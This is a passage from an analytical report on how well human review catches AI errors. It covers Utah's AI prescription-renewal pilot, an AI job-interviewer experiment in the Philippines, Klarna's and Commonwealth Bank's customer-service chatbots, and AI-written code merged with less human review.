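The doctors used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. Suppose a patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug, and a hospital blood test last month showed her kidneys were failing. She doesn't mention the result. The pill bottle and the pharmacy records look normal, so the AI recommends renewal, the doctor approves, and the case counts as agreement.

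A full medical record may contain information that pharmacy records lack, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, pregnancies and hospital discharge notes, according to a 6 May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). The doctor who wrote the original prescription might know some of this but may never hear of the renewal, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

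In the model by Amin and colleagues described earlier, this is a case of very high overlap, where the reviewer has little evidence beyond what the AI already has. The reviewer still has medical training and can notice that a test result is missing, as happened in many of the 65 cases. Automation bias could make even this help less likely, because the doctors started from a finished recommendation.

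The office considered requiring access to full records, but recommended only that Doctronic be required to encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. Patients could decline both. The office argued that the records would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in its own memo, the office describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, which are both on the list, and proposes requiring laboratory results for several other listed drugs.

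To find cases where a doctor agreed with the AI and both were wrong, the state could give independent doctors the full records for a random sample of patients, without the AI's recommendation, and ask them whether they would renew the prescription. It could also check how many patients needed hospital treatment after a renewal.

### How many clean cases a safety test needs

Even if the reviewers recognised every serious error, 250 cases would be too few to show that such errors are rare. If serious errors occur at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate that is still plausible is roughly 3/*n*, the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%.

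| Renewals reviewed without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 2,250 | 0.13% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A run of 250 renewals without a serious error therefore cannot rule out a serious error rate of one in 84. If the true rate were one in 1,000, such a run would still occur 78% of the time.

Counting by medication group helps, because nine clean groups would put the average rate below 0.13%. But the limit for any single group would still be 1.2%, and a group's results can miss problems with a dangerous drug if most of its prescriptions are for safer ones. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, was in the same group as statins and common blood pressure tablets, so a clean run of 250 might have included hardly any flecainide.

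The limits also rise if reviewers miss errors. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 250 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 2.4%. When an error is caused by information that neither the AI nor the doctor had, the catch rate may be close to zero, and then no number of clean reviews would show that such errors are rare.

Phase three, like the audit of mammograms, would reveal rare errors slowly. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and made a serious error in one of them, a 10% sample would include such an error about once every ten months.

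### The medical board's demand for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a doctor to reassess the patient, for example to adjust the dose or look for side effects and new drug interactions. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, similarly said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and someone has to judge whether the drug caused it.

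The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, and that this would not change until the AI had proved consistently safe. This was a reasonable answer about phase one, but it did not settle what evidence would justify ending it. The board has only an advisory role, so it cannot block the decision to end phase one. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

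According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic already hopes to add diabetes and weight-loss injections to the list once the system has proved safe.

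The office's memo supports her concern about responsibility. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says participating companies must have malpractice cover or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

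The office also emphasises that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription, and says licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". That claim is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, in which the state promised not to discipline doctors solely for allowing their names to be used on the AI's renewals. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has argued in *Health Affairs* for a separate system of licences for AI. This could at least give a regulator authority over the AI when no doctor has examined the case.

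After these criticisms the state removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list, which would leave 190 entries. The memo also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, start with a 30-day supply and see a doctor after about 90 days. Long-term users of the steroid prednisone would see a doctor after 60 days. The office's published summary of changes to the contract includes the two removals but none of these safeguards.

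### The argument from access, and the federal regulator

The case for the pilot starts from the harm done when people run out of medicine. The memo cites estimates that failure to take medication as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who cannot afford the drug.

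The usual alternative to the AI is also less thorough than the board's letter implies. Clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days (or the quantity last dispensed) without the prescriber's permission. The office acknowledges that this comparison has limits, since a pharmacist may know the customer, and missing records matter most for the long-term conditions that Doctronic's patients have.

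About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that it had no robust evidence of benefits either. It planned to measure most of the benefits in later phases. Patients can already renew online without an appointment while a doctor checks each request, so removing the doctor would improve access further only if a shortage of reviewers, or the wait for them, were keeping patients away. The state should find out whether this is happening before it stops having a doctor check each request.

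Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it did not plan to intervene. In January the agency had declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its remit. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the FDA could defer to the state or later require Doctronic to seek authorisation.

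### Doctors were still approving every renewal in October

Doctors were still involved in Utah's AI prescription renewals when some early coverage described the system as already working without them. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The original term ended that month. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme, but neither outlet mentions a formal extension or a move to phase two. All the published results therefore come from a system in which doctors approved the renewals.

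Utah has approved other pilots with the same staged design. Nolla Health's app, which opened to patients on 5 October, examines photographs of a patient's face and can prescribe eight topical acne treatments, including to people who have never used them. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, then checks at least 10% a month. The medical board chose the doctor who oversees these reviews, which avoids one weakness of the Doctronic data. Even if the first 100 reviews found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is easier to accept for a cream whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling than for a blood thinner.

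## Job interviews: a field experiment with an AI interviewer

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a randomised experiment at a recruitment firm in the Philippines that allows a direct comparison between AI and human interviewers. The firm divided job interviews much as Utah's prescription pilot divides its work, where a chatbot asks the questions and a doctor then decides.

The firm, PSG Global Solutions, hires entry-level customer service staff for large American and European companies. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the other 13,396 choose.

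### Which judgement the AI took over

Human and AI interviewers worked from the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. The AI interviewed applicants by telephone and told them at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

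The AI therefore replaced the interviewer's judgement about what to ask, when to probe an answer and when to stop. Recruiters still judged whether the applicant was good enough. The AI gave them no score or recommendation, so they had no advice to defer to. They could still make omission errors, because they could not weigh the answer to a question the AI never asked.

In practice, the human interviewers also rejected applicants. They ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the office. The AI did so in about 7% of its interviews, which left more of the rejections to the recruiters who reviewed the interviews.

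### More offers and more people starting work

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still in the job a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

In relative terms, the AI raised offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. When the researchers asked the firm's recruiters to predict the results, only 15% thought the AI would lead to more offers.

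Retention was higher only because more people started; in each group, 82% of those who started were still there after a month. If recruiters had become more lenient, a smaller share of their offers should have led to a job start, but the share rose from 65% to 68%. This rise is only indirect evidence of quality, because weaker applicants may have fewer alternatives and so be more likely to start. A revised version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), reports no decline in the productivity of the workers hired, which reduces this concern.

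Of the applicants who were offered a choice and made one, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the AI could call at any hour. The firm's procedure may also have raised the share, because the AI itself phoned people who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Those who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores. Of the AI's interviews, 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7% failed for technical reasons.

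### Why the AI's interviews may have been more useful

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to the AI collecting more of the information recruiters need. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of those run by humans. In the 2026 version of the paper, they call this "controlled variance", meaning that the AI asks questions more consistently than a large team of recruiters does but still adapts to each applicant.

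The transcripts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Applicants whose human interviews covered more topics received more offers, partly because interviewers stop early when an applicant is clearly unsuitable. Once the researchers allowed for test scores and other differences, the number of topics no longer predicted offers.

The two groups also differed in more than the interviewer. In the human group, recruiters judged interviews they had held themselves, while in the AI group they judged interviews they had taken no part in. Recruiters may be kinder to applicants they know only from a recording. An additional group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, would have separated this effect from that of the AI interviewer.

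Recruiters seem to have been wary of the AI's interviews. They scored them slightly higher than human interviews but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. Among applicants who came to the firm's offices, a one-standard-deviation increase in the interview score was associated with an increase of 9 percentage points in the chance of an offer after a human interview, but only about 4 points after an AI interview.

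### What reviewing does to the saving

Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview costs $1.30 at the lowest of three assumed prices. Setting up the AI system costs a one-off $10,000. At $1.30 per interview, if 5% of AI interviews crash and a person has to redo them, the savings cover the setup cost after about 9,400 interviews. These are adjusted estimates, not the firm's accounts.

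The calculation leaves out the time recruiters spend reviewing. A recruiter who held the interview already knows what the applicant said, while one who receives an AI interview has to read or listen to it. Suppose a human interview takes 15 minutes, so that a recruiter's time costs about 17 cents a minute in the Philippines. The table adds the extra reviewing time to the researchers' figures, including their estimates for countries with higher wages:

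| Extra reviewing per interview | Philippines ($2.48 per human interview) | Middle wages ($3.50) | High wages ($6.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,400 interviews to break even | 4,900 | 2,100 |
| 3 minutes | 17,900 | 7,500 | 2,900 |
| 5 minutes | 43,600 | 11,700 | 3,800 |
| 10 minutes | never | never | 19,800 |

In the Philippines, a little over six extra minutes of recruiter time per interview would cancel the saving. The typical AI interview lasted nearly ten minutes, so the firm saves money on interviews only if recruiters skim the transcript. At the middle AI price of $2.06, less than two extra minutes would cancel the saving, and at the highest price of $3.03, there is no saving.

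A firm with many vacancies may care more about the cost of each hire. From the same number of applicants, the AI interviewer produced 17% more workers who stayed at least a month, so it could cost 17% more per applicant without raising the cost of finding each of those workers.

The AI did not make hiring faster, because the typical wait between first contact and offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7 among successful applicants who applied remotely, which more than cancelled the time saved in arranging interviews. Recruiters had become the bottleneck, and an obvious next step is to automate part of their judgement. Entrepreneur's *Job-Seekers Are Facing a ‘Jarring’ New Interview Experience* describes a voice interviewer from the software company HireVue that gives recruiters a ranked set of candidates. HireVue says a human always makes the final decision, but if recruiters look only at the top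 of the ranking, no human decides about the candidates further down. Recruiters may also review candidates less carefully, as those in Dell'Acqua's study did when a good AI advised them. The Philippine results do not show whether either problem would occur, because that AI did not rank anyone.

### Other kinds of hiring

The setting suited an AI interviewer unusually well. Customer service staff talk to strangers on the telephone in English, so a telephone interview in English is a sample of the work. The firm hires continuously, and its recruiters decide only whether each applicant meets a minimum standard, without having to rank finalists. The firm also learns within weeks whether a new worker has turned up and stayed.

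The results probably carry over to other jobs with thousands of applicants and a standard list of questions, such as shop or warehouse work, although spoken answers may predict performance less well there. They are weak evidence about hiring managers or engineers, because interviewers for those jobs compare a few people in depth, may need specialist knowledge to follow up an answer, and often have to persuade the candidate to take the job. It can also take years to find out whether they chose well.

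### When many employers use the same AI

An experiment inside one firm cannot show what happens to an applicant who then applies elsewhere. If the AI misunderstands her accent, a second employer with a different interviewer gives her another chance, but one with the same AI may not. PSG already recruits for 43 client accounts, and Coffey reports in *Hired by a robot* that close to 800 organisations have signed up to a plan from the vendor TestGorilla that includes its AI interviewer.

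Researchers call reliance on one shared system "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can harm employers as well as applicants. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an AI available to both. The firms choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available. Human evaluators make mistakes independently, but the AI gives both firms the same ranking.

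Take three applicants, Ana, Ben and Carl, who would be worth $10,000, $2,000 and nothing to either firm. Every evaluator ranks Ben above Carl, but sometimes overlooks Ana's strengths and puts her last. A human does this 40% of the time and the AI only 20%. The average gain to a firm is then:

| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses a human** | $5,200 | $4,800 |
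| **This firm uses the AI** | $6,400 | $5,000 |

Each firm gains by choosing the AI, whatever the other firm does. But when both choose it, they get $5,000 each, less than the $5,200 each would get if both kept their human evaluators. With two human evaluators, Ana goes without a job only if both overlook her, which happens 16% of the time (40% × 40%). With the shared AI, she goes without a job 20% of the time, and the firms hire Ben and Carl instead.

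Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, at any level of human accuracy, some more accurate AI will produce this paradox if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either must still be better on average than the second. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. Not every more accurate AI will produce the paradox. In the example, an AI that overlooked Ana less than 16% of the time would leave both firms better off than two humans would.

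The employers' combined loss here is only about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on such losses in a related model of hiring, and also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The loss to Ana is larger, and it grows with the number of employers. Five independent human evaluators would all overlook her only 1% of the time, while an AI shared by five employers would still overlook her 20% of the time.

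### Evidence from 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for such repeated rejections in four million applications made between 2018 and 2022. All went through pymetrics, a company whose algorithms recommended for or against applicants based on how they played a set of online games. Employers didn't have to follow the recommendations, but the researchers count a negative recommendation as a rejection because employers seldom considered those applicants further.

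The algorithms rejected about 42% of applications on average. If each decision had been independent, roughly 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, when chance alone would have produced almost none. Both chance figures are rough because they ignore differences between positions. A few employers used exactly the same algorithm, but most of the overlap in rejections arose because Pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at every employer during that time.

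The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's algorithms, and every applicant would have passed at least 52. But applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of failing at all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the algorithms' decisions had been independent.

These data do not prove that the repeated rejections were mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, and people poorly suited to one job may be poorly suited to many. They compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, in which the companies' rejections looked independent of one another. But the comparison is inconclusive because that experiment's designers had made the applicants about equally appealing, which removed the main legitimate reason for repeated rejection. The pymetrics data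 also come from games rather than interviews, so they cannot show how often AI interviewers repeat one another's errors.

Averaging across employers can hide errors of this kind. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a gap small enough to pass the usual American test for discrimination. When the researchers tested each position separately, about one in ten positions failed the test for Black applicants.

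### Human interviewers also share biases

One defence of AI interviewers is that people are no better. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), a field experiment in which an AI assessed the interviews, Avery, Ip and colleagues found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's. In the Philippines, 6% of applicants who answered a survey after a human interview said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 3% after an AI interview, although the human figure rests on only about 20 people. Recruiters there also differed widely in how often they made offers.

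Inconsistency between interviewers is unfair at any one firm, but it gives someone like Ana a fresh chance at the next. A bias that every interviewer shares reduces that chance, as a monoculture does. Suppose that 20% of the time all human interviewers overlook her for the same reason, such as her accent, and that the rest of the time each has an independent 25% chance of overlooking her. Each still misses her 40% of the time, but the interviewers at both firms now miss her 25% of the time. The shared AI, which misses her 20% of the time, is then the better choice for her and for the firms.

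Whether to prefer the AI therefore depends on how often human interviewers at different firms make the same mistake, as well as on how often the AI and the human interviewers are wrong. The experiment with fictitious applications provides some evidence about shared mistakes. The applicants differed in characteristics such as name, race, gender and age. If most employers had strongly shared a bias against some of them, those applicants should have been rejected by every employer they applied to more often than chance predicts, but they were not. However, the experiment tested only responses to written applications, so it could not detect biases about accent or manner.

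The vendor of a shared AI can correct a fault for every employer at once, which is one advantage over a shared human prejudice. But somebody has to find the fault first, and each employer sees only its own rejections. Pymetrics voluntarily gave researchers its records, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

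## Customer service: staff cuts and rehiring

Customers can complain about wrong answers, so a company that uses AI for customer service should find the AI's mistakes sooner than an employer that uses AI to screen applicants. But the company still sees the savings before it sees the mistakes. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both announced that AI had taken over support work and later admitted that they had gone too far.

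Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. It first gave its support agents an AI "co-pilot" to assist them. Early in 2024 it let a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology settle customers' problems by itself. Human agents then dealt only with the problems the chatbot did not resolve.

### What Klarna claimed in 2024

OpenAI's *Klarna*, a supplier's page about its customer, lists results from the first month of Klarna's chatbot. The chatbot held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's support chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers rated it as highly as human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year. Fortune (2024) and many other outlets repeated these figures, all of which came from Klarna.

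In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that Klarna bought customer support from outside companies rather than employing agents itself. It normally needed about 3,000 agents and now needed 700 fewer. So the chatbot handled two-thirds of the chats but only 23% of the agents' work. The agents also answered the phone, and the difference would be fully explained if calls and other duties took about 65% of their time. If they took less, the chatbot must have handled the easier chats.

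If the chatbot handled the simpler questions, the other comparisons overstate its performance. Simple questions are quicker to answer and leave fewer people dissatisfied, so a chatbot that only equals the satisfaction score of human agents with harder questions may be doing worse than a person would on the same chats.

The drop from 11 minutes to 2 is also weak evidence about labour. Working 160 hours a month each, 700 agents would have had less than three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. The 11 minutes therefore probably included waiting, or agents were handling several chats at once.

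Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna's key test was whether the AI made fewer and less severe mistakes than people. That is a sensible test, but it requires giving the AI and people the same mix of chats. The Philippine recruitment firm made its groups comparable by assigning applicants to interviewers at random.

### The savings in Klarna's accounts

Klarna had to publish several years of costs in a filing when it prepared to sell shares in the United States. The newsletter Fintech Takes took the spending figures below from that filing, and Banking Dive reported the number of employees.

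| Year | Customer service and operations costs | Employees at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | 5,527 |
| 2023 | $240 million | 4,352 |
| 2024 | $203 million | 3,422 |

Costs fell by $37 million in the chatbot's first year, close to the promised $40 million, but they had fallen by $47 million the year before, when there was no chatbot. Fintech Takes infers that generative AI may have contributed less than Klarna's pitch to investors implied. That is reasonable, though the earlier savings may have been possible only once, and the value of purchases through Klarna grew by 27% over the two years. The $40 million was also the difference between Klarna's budget for outside agents and what it now expected to spend on them, so it depends on how generous the budget was.

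The right-hand column has almost nothing to do with the chatbot, because the agents whose work the chatbot took over were employed by suppliers, not by Klarna. The suppliers may have moved them to other clients or let them go.

### The return of some human agents

In 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that relying entirely on AI for customer support had lowered its quality, according to Investor.bg's *Klarna*. He said the company would soon look for more human agents to work in an "Uber type" of arrangement. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reported that in September he said Klarna had "over indexed" on cutting costs and had spent six months correcting course. He was referring to the whole company, including its marketing and software. Reuters counted just over two dozen vacancies and did not say that any were for support agents.

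Klarna reversed its plan for customer support without people, but the chatbot's role changed little. On the company's third-quarter results call in 2025, Siemiatkowski said the AI was doing the work of 853 agents, up 22% from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* reports that purchases through its network grew by 20% that year after adjustments, so the AI seems to have kept roughly its share of a growing volume of work.

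According to the annual report, customers can ask for a human agent or a callback if the assistant cannot resolve their problem. This option was not new, as Siemiatkowski had told CBS News in 2024 that people should still have the option of speaking to a human. The change he promised in 2025 was to have more people available to speak to customers.

Customers who don't notice a mistake won't ask for a person, though. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a late fee is correct, the customer may pay it. They may even give high marks in Klarna's survey, which asks whether support solved their problem and how satisfied they were.

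More recent results show no sign that customers left in large numbers. Klarna (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $1.04 billion, 27% more than a year earlier. But revenue depends on lending, new markets and many other factors, so it could easily have grown this much even if a modest number of customers left after a bad experience with support.

### Commonwealth Bank and the 2,000 calls

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) completely reversed its decision to cut 45 customer service jobs, which it had announced in July 2025 after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. The 45 jobs were among 90 being cut, according to Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025). The bank had said that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to a union statement reported in Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

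The Finance Sector Union disputed this. The union's *WIN* says that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank would not be open about call volumes.

On 21 August the bank reversed the 45 job cuts and confirmed to Information Age that its decision had been wrong. It apologised to the staff, who could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

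HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". This neither confirms nor denies that calls rose, so the evidence for a rise comes from the union and its members. Cyber Daily treats the bank's claim as false based on their reports. The withdrawal makes the union's account more believable, but the bank also had reason to end an embarrassing dispute that was under way in the same week as a government meeting on economic reform.

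Both sides could have been right about the calls. To use invented totals, if weekly calls rose from 50,000 before the bot to 53,000 with it, but would have reached 55,000 without it, the bot would have prevented 2,000 calls a week. The bot would be useful, but the bank would still need at least as many people as before.

The bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week also looks too small to explain cutting 45 jobs. It comes to about 44 calls per job, so if the jobs were full-time, at 38 hours a week, each employee would have had to spend about 51 minutes on every call. The cuts would make sense only if the bot also shortened the remaining calls or the bank had other reasons for them.

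### Why the savings appear before the costs

Suppose a company's support desk handles 12,000 cases a week, which take 10 minutes each on average. Each agent spends 25 hours a week on cases, so the desk needs 80 agents. Four-fifths of the cases are easy and take 6 minutes, while the rest are hard and take 26.

The company then introduces a chatbot that closes all the easy cases. One in ten of the customers it handles comes back because the answer was wrong or incomplete, and an agent needs 15 minutes to correct it.

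| | Cases a week | Minutes each | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, before the chatbot | 12,000 | 10 | 80 |
| Hard cases, after it | 2,400 | 26 | 42 |
| Easy cases that come back | 960 | 15 | 10 |
| Total for staff, after it | 3,360 | 23 | 51 |

(The agents in the last row add up to 51 before rounding.)

A manager who assumes that 80% of the cases make up 80% of the work will keep 16 agents. Together they have 400 hours a week, but the hard cases alone need 1,040. The chatbot replaces only about 29 agents, or 36%. The agents' average time per case also more than doubles, so they appear slower even though they handle each kind of case as fast as before.

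A manager can see on the first day how many chats a customer service bot closed and how quickly. Customers whose problems weren't solved come back over the following days and weeks, and some problems take longer to surface. Klarna's loans, for example, last about 40 days on average. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that returning a purchase has cancelled the debt, the customer might not find out until the payment is due. If a customer switches to a competitor without complaining, the loss appears only in later sales figures, where it is mixed with the effects of prices and advertising.

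Losing those customers can cancel out what the chatbot saves. If an agent costs $800 a week, 29 fewer agents save about $23,000. At 50 cents a case, the chatbot costs $4,800, which leaves roughly $18,200 a week. If each lost customer would have brought in $100 of profit, the saving disappears once the company loses 182 customers a week, fewer than 2% of those whose cases the chatbot closes. The company couldn't detect this loss from the share of chats resolved, which is 80% whether or not those customers leave.

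The company could find out by sending a random 5% of the easy cases to people. This would occupy about two agents and produce about 4,000 cases in two months. The company would follow both groups of customers for several months and compare how many contacted it again and how many stopped buying. If about a tenth of customers normally leave in that time, 4,000 cases would be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points.

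### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Klarna and CBA have become standard examples of companies that replace people with AI and then regret it. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* cites a CNBC report that around half of the companies that replaced employees with AI have made a costly return to human workers when the technology fell short.

The share of companies that rehire can be a very misleading guide to the share of jobs restored. If 100 companies each cut 100 jobs and half of them later rehire 10 people each, only 5% of the jobs have come back. A yes-or-no question about whether a company reversed course would also put Klarna, whose chatbot took on more work after the admission, in the same category as CBA, which withdrew its cuts altogether.

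Questions about regret are even harder to interpret. An executive may regret a round of layoffs because she thinks the AI could not do the work, but also for reasons that are not evidence about AI, such as thinking that the company chose the wrong people or handled the departures badly.

Several of the organisations behind such surveys sell related services. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, Careerminds sells support for laid-off employees, and Robert Half earns fees for finding staff. Findings that companies cut jobs carelessly or need to rehire help to sell these services. The answers may still be accurate, but this commercial interest is a reason to check the exact question, who answered it, and how many of them had cut jobs because of AI.

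Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, has predicted how many companies will reverse course on staff cuts. Such a prediction is expert opinion, even when it accompanies a survey. It becomes evidence about rehiring only after the predicted date has passed and someone has counted the companies that rehired.

Payroll records would be better evidence because they show when people left, whether the employer filled their jobs again and at what wage, without relying on a manager's memory or candour. Klarna's own payroll would still have missed the main change there, because the agents were employed by other companies. For outsourced work, researchers would also need the suppliers' records, or at least the client's spending. This is why the support costs in Klarna's filing are more informative than its headcount.

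Surveys of companies that cut jobs also leave out companies that used AI for the work but kept their staff. Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, introduced a chatbot that handles about 47% of customer enquiries, according to IBTimes UK. It retrained many of the affected employees as interior design advisers instead of eliminating around 8,500 jobs. The interior design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024, but it is unclear from that figure how much the retrained staff contributed.

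### Job cuts with other causes

Some of the cuts that companies and journalists attribute to AI would have happened without it. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* says that Klarna shrank from around 7,000 employees in 2022 to about 3,000, and that Siemiatkowski ties the change to AI. But Klarna was already down to 5,527 employees at the end of 2022, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna had cut about 800 jobs that year because investors' mood had changed, and that people had wrongly connected those layoffs with the chatbot.

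The later decline looks much like the result of a hiring freeze. Siemiatkowski says that about 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna had replaced none of them, its 5,527 employees would have fallen to about 4,420 after one year and 3,540 after two. The actual figures were 4,352 and 3,422. This explains how the staff left, but not how Klarna managed without them. AI may well have helped. Klarna says that its revenue grew by 104% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while its operating expenses fell by 8%. The company also had a motive to credit AI, since it was about to ask investors to buy its shares.

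The forecast in Entrepreneur's headline looks doubtful by the same arithmetic. Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 as people leave, without layoffs. If 20% left each year and none were replaced, Klarna would get there in two years, so his forecast implies that it will keep hiring.

The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, said that CBA was using AI as a cover for cutting secure jobs and was also moving work to India. She represents the people who stood to lose their jobs, and her claim remains an allegation. It would explain why the bank announced so many cuts for so few calls, but a careless estimate would explain that too. If she is right, the withdrawal of the cuts is weak evidence of how well the voice bot worked.

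## Software: code that no person reviews

Programmers at a software company usually need a colleague's approval before they add code to a product. They submit a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or remove and briefly describes the change. The colleague reads it, comments, and approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, the author merges the change into the shared code. As AI writes more of the code, companies are handing this review to AI too, or skipping it.

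Code reviewers spend much of their effort on things other than finding bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which most of the issues reviewers raised concerned maintainability, meaning how easily someone else can understand and change the code later. Reviewers also suggest better designs and learn how other people's parts of the product work.

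AI reduces the time needed to write code much more than the time needed to review it. Suppose each programmer on a team submits 20 changes a month, and each change takes a colleague half an hour to review. Each programmer then spends 10 hours a month reviewing. If AI doubles both the number of changes and their length, reviewing takes each programmer 40 hours a month, a quarter of their working time.

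### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use.

By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month, is a gain of 46%. That estimate is uncertain because developers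 chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

Review changed more than the target did:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

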